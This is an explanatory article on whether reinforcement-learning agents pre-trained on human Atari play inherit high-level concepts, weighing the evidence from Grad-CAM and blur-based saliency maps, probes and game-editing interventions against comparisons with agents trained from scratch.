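# Evidence that reinforcement learning agents acquire high-level concepts from pre-training

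## Pre-training, feature maps and what would count as evidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workbench. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in most current work that rule is a neural network. The network can start from random weights or from weights shaped by earlier training on data such as recordings of human play, photographs, video or text. That earlier training is called pre-training, and continuing to train the same network on the target task is called fine-tuning.

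Pre-trained agents often learn faster than agents that start from random weights. One possible explanation is that they retain knowledge from pre-training. For example, a network trained on human play may already distinguish the paddle from the ball before it earns its first point. A high-level concept is a property of the situation that people would name, such as an object, a distance or a plan, rather than an edge or a pixel value. Neither faster learning nor a visualization of the network's internals is enough on its own to establish whether an agent has acquired such concepts from pre-training.

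### Learning from reward and learning from pixels

At every time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is just a number. The aim, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They maximise the expected value of the return

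Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at a given step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. In the game of Pong the reward is 1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. Nothing in that signal refers to a ball. Training adjusts the weights so that actions which led to a better return than expected become more probable, and whatever the network comes to compute about balls and paddles is a by-product of those adjustments.

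Engineers gave older systems hand-made inputs such as the position of the ball, but an agent that learns from the screen has to find its own. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the problem into feature learning (computing useful quantities from the image) and policy learning (choosing actions from those quantities). They attribute much of the slowness of such agents to having to do both at once. A weak policy seldom earns the rewards that would improve the features, and without better features the policy stays weak. Pre-training can provide a more frequent training signal. For example, behaviour cloning is supervised training to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation, so every recorded frame has a label, whereas a game of Pong can run for many frames between points.

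### The standard Atari network

Games for the Atari 2600 console became a common test bed, and many of the agents tested on them share one network design. Mnih and colleagues published it in 2015, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) restates its dimensions. The input is the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It includes several frames because a single one would show a ball's position but not its direction.

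Three convolutional layers process these frames. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by its weights, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting grid of outputs is the filter's feature map, and high values mark places where the image matches the filter's pattern. The second and third layers do the same to the previous layer's feature maps.

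| Layer | Filters or units | Filter size and step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters | 8 × 8, step 4 | 32 maps of 20 × 20 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters | 4 × 4, step 2 | 64 maps of 9 × 9 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters | 3 × 3, step 1 | 64 maps of 7 × 7 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | – | 512 numbers |
| Output | one per action | – | one number per action |

Each value in the third layer's 7 by 7 maps depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, and neighbouring patches lie 8 pixels apart. The patches are large enough for a filter to respond to a whole object, but its map locates the object only roughly. The fully connected layer takes all 3,136 map values as input and holds about 1.6 million weights, roughly 95 per cent of the network. A study that examines only feature maps therefore leaves out most of the network's weights.

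The outputs mean different things in different algorithms. In Q-learning, each output estimates the return from taking one action. De la Cruz and colleagues use A3C, an actor-critic method in which the action outputs give the probability of choosing each action and one extra output estimates the return expected from the current state.

A feature map can correspond to something a person would recognise. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) recorded videos of every activation in an agent while it played Seaquest, an undersea shooting game, and noticed a filter in the third convolutional layer that seemed to respond to submarines. They then searched the agent's play for the image patches that activated this filter most strongly, and found that the patches showed submarines.

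### Saliency maps, probes and interventions

A saliency map is a heatmap over the input that shows which regions are estimated to be important for the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues make one in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) by blurring a small patch of the frame, measuring how much the action outputs change, and repeating this across the frame. Other methods, including Grad-CAM, use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a pixel or a feature map.

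A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activations. For example, a probe might predict which column the ball is in from the 512 activations of the fully connected layer. If it does well on frames it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the ball's column.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the environment or the activations that tests whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. A researcher might move the ball left, or keep the ball in place and edit the activations so that the probe's reading shifts left, and then check whether the paddle goes left.

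### Four different claims

Suppose that an agent has learned Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball and a paddle, after pre-training on human play, and that someone reports that it "knows about the paddle". The report could mean any of these:

- a visualisation marks the paddle;
- a probe can decode the paddle's position from the activations;
- the agent's behaviour depends on that information;
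- the information came from pre-training.

A heatmap marks regions of the image. With the blurring method, a mark shows that the pixels in that region affect the output, because the blur is a small intervention on the input. But the region around a moving ball also contains motion, contrast and whatever the ball is about to hit, and the heatmap does not show which of these affects the output.

Decoding gives better evidence of a concept, but a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe for grammatical category in a language model may rely mainly on which word is present, and predict the category only because particular words go with particular categories. The same problem could arise in Pong, where a good player keeps the paddle level with the ball. A probe for the ball's height could then score well on activations that encode only the paddle's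 height.

Even if a probe detects information that is present in a network's activations, the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input, to test image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count.

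The mismatch between what probes detect and what models use is also a matter of degree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations into separate features and removed them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped that output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two earlier experiments, one of which concluded that probes can find features a model uses and the other that they do not always do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes to generate hypotheses and confirm them with other methods, such as interventions.

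That advice is sound but not always easy to follow. Such and colleagues say that freely changing the rules of an Atari game would mean learning to program the console in assembly language, and they added noise to the observations instead. This difficulty may be one reason why work on Atari agents has relied so heavily on visualisation.

To test whether a concept came from pre-training, one has to compare networks with different training histories. Heatmaps, probes and interventions can all give clear results on a finished agent without showing when the network acquired the concept.

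### The four networks of a full comparison

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) sets out four networks that need to be compared for image classification, and the same comparison applies directly to agents. The four are a randomly initialised network with no training, a pre-trained network before fine-tuning, the same network after fine-tuning on the target task, and a network trained on the target task from scratch.

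| Pair | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Randomly initialised and pre-trained | What pre-training added to whatever the architecture yields with random weights |
| Pre-trained and fine-tuned | What training on the task kept, changed or erased |
| Randomly initialised and trained from scratch | What reward alone taught |
| Fine-tuned and trained from scratch | What difference pre-training made to the finished agent |
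| Pre-trained and trained from scratch | Whether the two kinds of training lead to the same concepts |
| Randomly initialised and fine-tuned | The joint effect of pre-training and reward, with no way to divide the credit |

The untrained network is a nontrivial baseline because its random filters still pass on a distorted copy of the image. A probe may therefore locate a bright ball in a network that has learned nothing.

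A network trained from scratch is the most important comparison for the claim about origin, because reward alone can produce recognisable features. The submarine filter that Such and colleagues found belonged to an agent with no pre-training. Greydanus and colleagues saved copies of a Breakout agent as it trained from random weights, and its saliency maps went from unfocused to centred on the ball and the paddle. A ball feature in a fine-tuned agent might therefore have come from reward alone. Better evidence that a concept came from pre-training would be finding it in the pre-trained network and in the fine-tuned agent, where it affects behaviour, but not in agents trained from scratch, or only later in their training. If agents trained from scratch also have the concept, the fine-tuned agent may have kept it or learned it again, and only copies saved during fine-tuning could help decide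 which.

A concept may be missing from an agent trained from scratch only because the agent still plays badly, so the comparison should hold at equal scores as well as at equal amounts of training. The collection that Such and colleagues released allows this comparison because it includes networks saved before training, after 400 million and 1 billion game frames, and when they reached human-level scores.

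One run of each kind is also too few. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the similarity between two networks' features, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on chest X-rays. In the first layer, a fine-tuned network scored 0.62 against the pre-trained network it started from and 0.004 against a network trained from scratch. Two networks trained from scratch scored only 0.002 against each other, so the 0.004 is not by itself evidence of an effect of pre-training. Networks can reach similar accuracy with quite different internal features, so a low similarity score does not show that they lack a concept in common. The fine-tuned network's similarity to the pre-trained one also fell with depth, to 0.05 in the last group of layers, where one would look for high-level concepts.

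Weights that change little during training do not prove that a network is reusing what they encode. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) describes reuse after fine-tuning as hard to measure directly and uses weight drift as indirect evidence. But Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfusion* that the lowest layers of a large image network changed little in training even when they had started out random and so contained nothing to reuse.

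### Why faster learning settles so little

If a pre-trained network already computes "ball" and "paddle", reinforcement learning only has to link them to actions, so the agent learns faster. But the agent could also learn faster if the network had kept only much simpler features from pre-training.

An agent that benefits from pre-training might have inherited only low-level features, such as edge filters, rather than high-level concepts. Raghu and colleagues trained networks to diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When they copied only some of the layers and left the rest random, the first layer gave the largest single gain in training speed. They then filled that layer with synthetic filters for edges and stripes, computed from a formula without any pre-training, and it worked just as well.

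Well-scaled weights can speed up training by themselves. If the weights are too large or too small on average, signals grow or fade as they pass through the network's layers, and training slows down. Raghu and colleagues took the mean and variance of the pre-trained weights in each layer and drew new random weights with the same mean and variance. This destroys every feature and keeps only the scale, yet training still sped up markedly. With 10,000 training images, the area under the ROC curve was 93.3 per cent from ordinary random weights, 94.4 per cent from rescaled random weights and 94.8 per cent from the real pre-trained weights (guessing scores 50).

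Neyshabur and colleagues came to a similar result by cutting the target task's images into blocks and shuffling them, down to single pixels, which makes any visual feature from pre-training useless. Fine-tuned networks still learned at nearly the same speed, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically. On photographs and clip art, however, the fine-tuned networks' advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as it should if it came from reused features. Learning speed, the measure most often reported for pre-trained agents, was therefore weaker evidence of feature reuse than accuracy.

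Some evidence suggests that networks do reuse pre-trained features. *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) repeated the rescaling test with little data and found that real pre-trained weights did much better than random weights with the same mean and spread, and took this as a sign of genuine reuse. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) had already shown that transferred weights can improve performance on new images even after extensive fine-tuning. Raghu and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. With 5,000 images, copying only the first layer raised the score from 92.2 to 92.9 per cent, and copying all the layers raised it to 94.6. The pre-trained weights probably contributed more than edge filters and scale, though not necessarily anything a person would name.

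All of these experiments used image classifiers, many of them far larger than the Atari network, which has about 1.7 million weights. The closest in size are two small networks that Raghu and colleagues built, with 1.1 million and 2.1 million weights. Pre-training barely changed their final scores, and later training erased some of the edge filters that the larger one started with. Training might overwrite an Atari agent's pre-trained features in the same way, but the comparison is loose because a classifier learns from a fixed set of images, while an agent's training data depend on how it acts. De la Cruz and colleagues copied their whole pre-trained network into the agent, including the output layer, which encodes a rough imitation of the human player. An agent that begins by playing a little like a person may reach rewards sooner and so collect better data, which could also speed up its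 early learning, whatever its feature maps contain.

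## Atari agents pre-trained on human play: comparing their saliency maps

In 2018, de la Cruz and colleagues studied what agents retain from pre-training. They trained networks to imitate a person playing Atari games, trained them further with reinforcement learning, and compared saliency maps from before and after. They concluded that pre-training had taught the networks useful features and that the final agents had kept some of them. The learning results are strong in some games, but the maps support a weaker conclusion, partly because of how the researchers computed them and partly because they showed no map of an agent trained from scratch.

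### Recording a player and training on the recordings

A non-expert who had the rules and a list of keys played six games (Asterix, Breakout, MsPacman, NameThisGame, Pong and SpaceInvaders). The researchers saved every fourth frame with the player's action, because their agents would also choose an action every four frames. Four to ten rounds of each game produced between 10,190 states (Breakout) and 21,674 (Pong). The play was not very good. Pong results ranged from a 13-point loss to a 5-point win, and the best Breakout score was 59, compared with an average of about 400 for the trained agents.

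The classifier has the same design as the agent, minus the output that estimates the return. It gives a probability q(a | s) for every action a in the situation s. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one recorded frame is

L = −log q(a* | s)

where a* is the action the player took. The loss is zero when the network gives that action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The player's mistakes count as correct answers, so the labels are noisy. They are also lopsided. A Breakout player mostly does nothing while the ball travels away from the paddle, and a network could get most frames right by always predicting "no action". To prevent this, the researchers drew training batches with a fairly balanced mix of actions.

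Pre-training ran for 750,000 updates on batches of 32 states. MsPacman had 14,504 recorded states, so each was used about 1,650 times on average. *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2017), which reported an earlier version of the experiment, stopped after 150,000 updates because the training loss was already close to zero in all three of its games. The 2018 networks therefore had ample opportunity to memorise their recordings, so a low loss on them would not show that the networks could predict the player's actions in a new game.

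The researchers then copied the classifier's weights into an A3C agent, except that the return estimate started from random weights. They divided the weights and biases of the action output layer by the largest output value recorded during training, because the values otherwise tended to explode. This division made the action probabilities more even but kept their order, so at the start of reinforcement learning the agent's most probable action in any frame was still the classifier's guess at what the player would have done.

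A3C ran 16 copies of the game in parallel, each of which updated a shared network after at most 20 actions. How far an update raises or lowers the probability of an action depends on the advantage:

A = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

The advantage is the discounted reward over the next n steps, plus the network's estimate V of the return after that, minus its estimate of the return at the start. Every agent trained for 50 million steps (200 million game frames), and the researchers ran each condition four times. After every million steps, they measured the average score over 125,000 test steps.

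### What pre-training added to the scores

The main measure is total reward, the area under the curve of test score against training steps. Both learning early and ending with a high score increase it.

The largest improvement they report is 67.36 per cent, for a pre-trained agent in MsPacman. But that agent also differs from the baseline, plain A3C, in how it handles rewards. Plain A3C clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100 both count as 1. The pre-trained agent used the transformed Bellman operator, which keeps the raw rewards and compresses the estimated returns with the function

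h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The function h maps a return of 10 to about 2.4 and a return of 100 to about 10, so the agent can still tell large rewards from small ones.

De la Cruz and colleagues also trained agents with this reward treatment but without pre-training, so one can calculate the effect of pre-training alone from their published totals.

| Game | Pre-training and transformed returns together | Pre-training alone, clipped rewards | Pre-training alone, transformed returns |
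|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | +15% | −18% | −3% |
| Breakout | +8% | +11% | +8% |
| MsPacman | +67% | +33% | +62% |
| NameThisGame | +16% | +1% | +8% |
| Pong | +18% | +20% | +55% |
| SpaceInvaders | +21% | +15% | +11% |

In MsPacman, most of the published gain remains, because the new reward treatment alone added only 3 per cent and pre-training added 62 per cent on top of it. In NameThisGame and SpaceInvaders, about half of the gain disappears. In Asterix, it becomes a small loss, well within the variation between runs.

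The figure for Pong rises, mainly because the transformed returns are poorly suited to the game. A point in Pong is already worth 1, and h shrinks it to about 0.42, which the researchers think slowed learning. The percentage also exaggerates the difference, because Pong scores can be negative. Averaged over training, the agent without pre-training won by about 12 points and the pre-trained one by about 19. Measured from the worst possible score, −21, that is an improvement of about 20 per cent.

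In Pong and Breakout, the two games whose saliency maps the researchers analyse, pre-training made the agents with transformed returns learn faster but hardly changed their final scores. These agents finished with 20.0 in Pong with pre-training and 19.8 without it, and with 398 and 391 in Breakout.

These figures can't distinguish the effect of better features from that of starting with a rough imitation of the player. That head start could have been large in MsPacman, where the player's lowest score, 4,020, was higher than any agent's average at any point in training. But the player also roughly matched or beat the best agents in Asterix, where pre-training did not help. The study did not test agents that started from rescaled random weights, the control that Raghu and colleagues used for image classifiers. Copying only some of the pre-trained layers gave results that varied from game to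 game.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

To see what the networks had learned, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, because deeper layers tend to respond to more complex content and the fully connected layers that follow lose the spatial arrangement. It can explain the score an agent gives to an action such as "up", just as it explains the score an image classifier gives to a class such as "dog".

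The calculation starts by running the network on a frame and recording the 64 feature maps of the third layer, M₁ to M₆₄, along with the score y of the chosen action. It then finds the gradient of y with respect to each cell of each map. Averaging the gradients over a map's 49 cells gives one weight for the whole map:

αₖ = (1/49) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Mₖ(i, j)

If the weight is positive, more activity in the map tends to raise the action's score, and if it is negative, more activity tends to lower it. The last step multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

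S(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖMₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues rectify the sum, meaning they set negative values to zero, so that the heatmap shows only what counts in favour of the class. Negative cells probably belong to other classes, and without rectification the heatmaps sometimes marked more than the target object.

The score y is normally the network's output before conversion into probabilities. De la Cruz and colleagues also describe it that way, although their formula defines it as the probability itself. With the pre-probability score, Grad-CAM can mark something as important even if it has no effect on what the agent does. This can happen when something raises every action's score equally, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

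### Rectifying the weights instead of the sum

De la Cruz and colleagues found that the standard formula did not give an interpretable picture for A3C. They decided to emphasise the maps with positive weights, which they took to be the most important features, and so rectified the weights before adding up the maps:

S′(i, j) = Σₖ max(0, αₖ)Mₖ(i, j)

To see what this changes, suppose the layer has only two 2-by-2 maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.4.

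| Cell | Map 1 (weight 0.5) | Map 2 (weight −0.4) | Weighted sum | Standard heatmap | Modified heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the bottom right cell, the evidence against the action outweighs the evidence for it. The standard heatmap leaves this cell blank, but the modified one marks it as strongly as the top left cell. Since the values in the feature maps are never negative, leaving out the negative terms can only raise a cell's total. The modified heatmap therefore marks every cell that the standard one marks, and often others.

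This matters particularly for the randomly initialised network. About half of its 64 maps should get positive weights by chance. In the standard formula, the positive and negative maps partly cancel out. The modified formula instead adds up the outputs of about 32 random filters, which are likely to be active wherever the frame has strong contrast. If the untrained network's heatmap covers most of the screen, the modified formula may be partly responsible.

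Both versions also average the gradients. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that this step sometimes makes Grad-CAM highlight locations that the model did not use. In the example above, map 1 could have its weight of 0.5 because the gradient is 2 in the top left cell and 0 in the other three. The activity in its bottom right cell would then have no effect on the score, but Grad-CAM would give it the same weight as the activity in the top left.

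Averaging the gradients over each map does no harm if the network itself averages each map before computing its outputs, because all the cells of a map then have the same gradient. The Atari network has separate weights for every cell, which an agent needs because the right action depends on where things are. Suppose one map responds to the ball in Pong. Activity near the top of the map should favour moving up, and activity near the bottom should count against it. The positive and negative gradients could nearly cancel when averaged, and Grad-CAM would then leave out the ball even though the agent's choice depended on it.

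### The resolution of the maps

The heatmap has as many cells as a feature map in the third layer, so it is a grid of 7 by 7. The patch of the frame that affects a single cell grows from layer to layer. Each layer adds (filter width − 1) times the distance, in pixels, between neighbouring cells in the layer before:

- a cell in the first layer depends on a patch 8 pixels wide, and neighbouring patches are 4 pixels apart;
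- a cell in the second layer depends on 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels, with patches 8 pixels apart;
- a cell in the third layer depends on 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels, with patches still 8 pixels apart.

Each cell of the heatmap therefore depends on 18 per cent of the frame. The ball in Pong is a pixel or two across at this size. When it is near the middle of the screen, it lies within the patches of 16 to 25 of the 49 cells.

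Stretching the heatmap over the frame can make it look more precise than it is. The bottom row of cells then covers the lowest 12 rows of pixels, which is about where the paddle is in Breakout. But those cells depend on the lowest 36 rows, or 43 per cent of the screen, so a bright area at the bottom could come from the paddle or from a falling ball.

### Paddles before reinforcement learning, the ball after it

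De la Cruz and colleagues compared a randomly initialised network, the pre-trained classifier, and the final agent, which was pre-trained and then trained by reinforcement learning with transformed returns. They had the final agent play one game of up to 5,000 steps, saved the frames, and ran the other two networks on them. The paper shows heatmaps for a sequence of five frames from Pong and five from Breakout, and the researchers published videos for all six games.

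| Network | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised | Most of the screen, more at the top (where the score is) and bottom than in the middle | The top, with the bricks stronger than the score, and nothing at the bottom |
| Pre-trained classifier | Both paddles | The paddle |
| Final agent | Mainly the ball, with weaker activation around the paddles | Mainly the ball |

The researchers attribute the second row to the pre-training task, since the paddle is the object whose movement is most closely related to the player's key presses. In the final agent, the marked region in Pong roughly follows the ball from the bottom left to the top right of the screen. The researchers say the weaker activation around the paddles is inherited from the pre-trained model, and that the videos show more clearly that features from pre-training are also important in the final policy.

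The difference between the untrained network and the classifier is good evidence that pre-training taught the network something about the game. In Breakout, the bottom of the screen went from the least important region to the most important. Changing the overall scale of the weights should not cause that, though maps from several random networks would have made the comparison stronger.

### Whether the final agent inherited the paddle

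The classifier may have learned only a little about the paddle. Its input covers four frames, which show which way the paddle has just been moving. A player holding down a key will usually still be holding it a fraction of a second later. The classifier could therefore predict many actions by finding the paddle and assuming it will keep moving the same way, without representing where the ball is going or that the paddle can hit it.

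The researchers' explanation also does not account for the opponent's paddle in Pong, which the player never controls. That paddle tends to follow the ball, so the classifier may have used its position as an indirect clue to what the player would do.

De la Cruz, Du and Taylor acknowledged in a follow-up, *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), that features focused on the player's actions might not generalise well to new play. They added two pre-training objectives, predicting the return and reconstructing the input frames, which they hoped would produce more general features. In MsPacman, agents pre-trained to imitate the player and predict the return reached about 8,000 points, as did agents pre-trained on all three objectives. Both did much better than agents pre-trained only to imitate. All of these agents also learned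 from their own best past play, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2018. In Pong, the agents pre-trained only to imitate learned fastest.

The MsPacman result could mean that imitation produced features that were too narrow. But training on returns also gave agents a pre-trained return estimate, which agents pre-trained only to imitate had to learn from random weights. This could have helped the agents trained on returns even if their other features were no better. The researchers left comparing the features from different kinds of pre-training to future work.

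In the 2018 agents, the strongest activation after reinforcement learning was around the ball, but the ball did not stand out in the classifier's heatmaps. If the heatmaps are right, the final agent's most important feature probably came from reinforcement learning. The remaining evidence that the agents inherited features from pre-training is the weaker activation around the paddles, which has other possible explanations. The cells near a paddle also respond to the ball when it comes close, and the modified formula can mark a region even when that region lowers the action's score overall.

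Using the same frames for all three networks made the heatmaps easier to compare, but the frames came from an agent that wins at Pong by about 20 points. The classifier had learned from a much weaker player, so some of the situations may have been unlike those in its training data. Each heatmap also explains the action its own network chose. If the classifier would move the paddle up where the final agent would keep it still, their heatmaps could differ even if the two networks had the same features. Computing all three heatmaps for the same action would have avoided this problem.

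The researchers also judged the heatmaps by eye. They could have measured what share of the activation fell on the cells around the paddles and averaged it over the saved frames and the four runs. Without this measurement, it is hard to tell how strong the remaining activation around the paddles is. It is even hard to tell whether it exceeds the untrained network's activation there, since that network's heatmap for Pong covers most of the screen.

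A heatmap from an agent trained from scratch would have helped most. The researchers already had such agents, with the same reward treatment and four runs per game, so the comparison would have needed no further training. In Pong and Breakout, these agents finished with nearly the same scores as the pre-trained ones, so the heatmaps would have compared agents that play about equally well.

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, come close to this comparison by applying Grad-CAM to A3C agents that were not pre-trained on human play. One Pong agent had trained for only 500,000 frames and won by 15 points on average, and its heatmap was centred on the ball in several frames. Another had trained for at least 40 million frames and won every test game 21–0, mostly by repeating a single shot that the opponent could not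 return. The paper also shows Pong heatmaps that mark both paddles and, faintly, the whole court except for the ball. Activation around the ball and around the paddles can therefore appear without pre-training. The Breakout agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained from random weights also developed saliency around the ball and the paddle, although they used a different method.

The two Grad-CAM studies are not directly comparable, because Weitkamp and colleagues took their frames from a game that one of them played and changed the formula in a different way. They compressed negative totals into the range between −1 and 0 instead of setting them to zero. If they then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, cells with no evidence either way would appear moderately active, and only cells that counted against the action would be dark. This might explain why the court was faintly marked everywhere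 except at the ball.

Even so, their results show that activation around the paddles is not a reliable sign of pre-training on human play. De la Cruz and colleagues' agents may still have inherited a paddle feature. Heatmaps from copies saved during fine-tuning could have helped settle this, but the researchers showed none.

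## Whether saliency maps show what an agent has learned

Greydanus and colleagues saved copies of their agents during training, and their results are the strongest argument for using saliency maps to study learning. Their agents started from random weights, but the same method could follow a pre-trained agent through fine-tuning. Other researchers have since tested saliency maps by changing the game, scrambling the network's weights and recording where people look. Their results suggest that a map can often show which parts of the screen affect an agent's output, but can rarely show which concept, if any, the agent is using.

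### How blurring produces a saliency map

The method blurs one small patch of the current frame at a time. For a patch centred on the pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B

where I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over a few pixels. Blurring a ball makes its exact position uncertain. Earlier methods covered the patch with a grey square, which adds new edges and can look like an object.

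The saliency of the patch is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ is the output for action a before conversion into probabilities, and z′ₐ is the same output for the altered frame. A second map uses the squared change in the agent's estimate of the return. Greydanus and colleagues centred a patch on every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 extra runs of the network, and stretched the results over the image.

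In SpaceInvaders, the maps of half-trained agents centred on the shield in front of the ship, and the agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming. Later in training, the maps highlighted individual aliens, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen. In Breakout, the map for the return estimate eventually highlighted the upper left corner of the wall, where strong agents dig a tunnel so the ball can bounce around behind the bricks.

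The maps of a strong Pong agent were more surprising: as the ball approached, they marked the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball and the opponent moving predictably, which leaves the agent little need to check the ball in every frame. But their agents had a memory that carried information from earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. An agent tracking the ball in memory might therefore produce a map that doesn't mark the ball, so a blank region doesn't prove that the agent lacks a concept.

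### Agents that read the answer off the screen

The researchers also tested their method on agents whose strategy they knew in advance. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode the action that an expert agent was most likely to take. They then used behaviour cloning to train networks to predict the expert's actions. They trained a control group in the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

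In all three games, the agents with useful hints had strong saliency on the hint pixels, while the control agents had it on the game itself. This is good evidence that saliency maps can find a region that an agent depends on.

Saliency maps also helped people who were not experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a control agent and an agent that relied on the hints, both playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 35.5 per cent chose the control agent and 48.4 per cent chose the other. After seeing the saliency maps, 58.1 per cent chose the control agent and 25.8 per cent chose the other.

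This was an easy case because the hint pixels, unlike a paddle or a ball, had only one possible use and were away from everything else on the screen.

### How researchers have used the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers to find out how often researchers test what they infer from saliency maps. They found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers contained 46 claims. All 46 treated a salient region as the thing the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the untested claims, including their account of the Pong agent.

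Two of the tested claims came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara, who changed the games to check them. Their visualisations suggested that a MsPacman agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In SpaceInvaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. Both results supported the claim of memorisation far better than a saliency map alone could.

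Some other claims would be hard to test. One paper said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, based on saliency maps of agents they had trained from random weights. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Toybox doesn't require the assembly-language programming that had deterred Such and colleagues from changing a game's rules.

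Another advantage of changing the game is that the frames can stay realistic. Blurring a patch produces a frame that the game would never show, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. If a researcher moves a tunnel in Breakout a few columns to the right, the result is still an ordinary Breakout screen. An agent that has learned about tunnels in general should respond to the new tunnel much as it did to the old one.

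The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. It was based on the high saliency of the tunnel in the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency around the tunnel grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirroring the whole scene. Neither change produced a matching pattern of saliency around the tunnel.

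This result is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but the saliency map of the original frame may still have been accurate. The Atari network has separate weights for each part of the screen, so an agent that usually digs on one side could learn to use a gap there without learning anything about gaps elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues also did not directly test whether the agent aimed at the tunnel, because they measured only saliency and not where it sent the ball.

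The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number at similar intervals;
- they fixed it for the whole game;
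- they started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned different rewards under each change, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to that in normal games. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four conditions. Even at 0.274, one accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them. With so many time steps, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so the size of the correlations matters more here than their significance.

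The saliency map highlighted the score, and changing the score did affect how the agent played. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it could not show what the agent used the score for.

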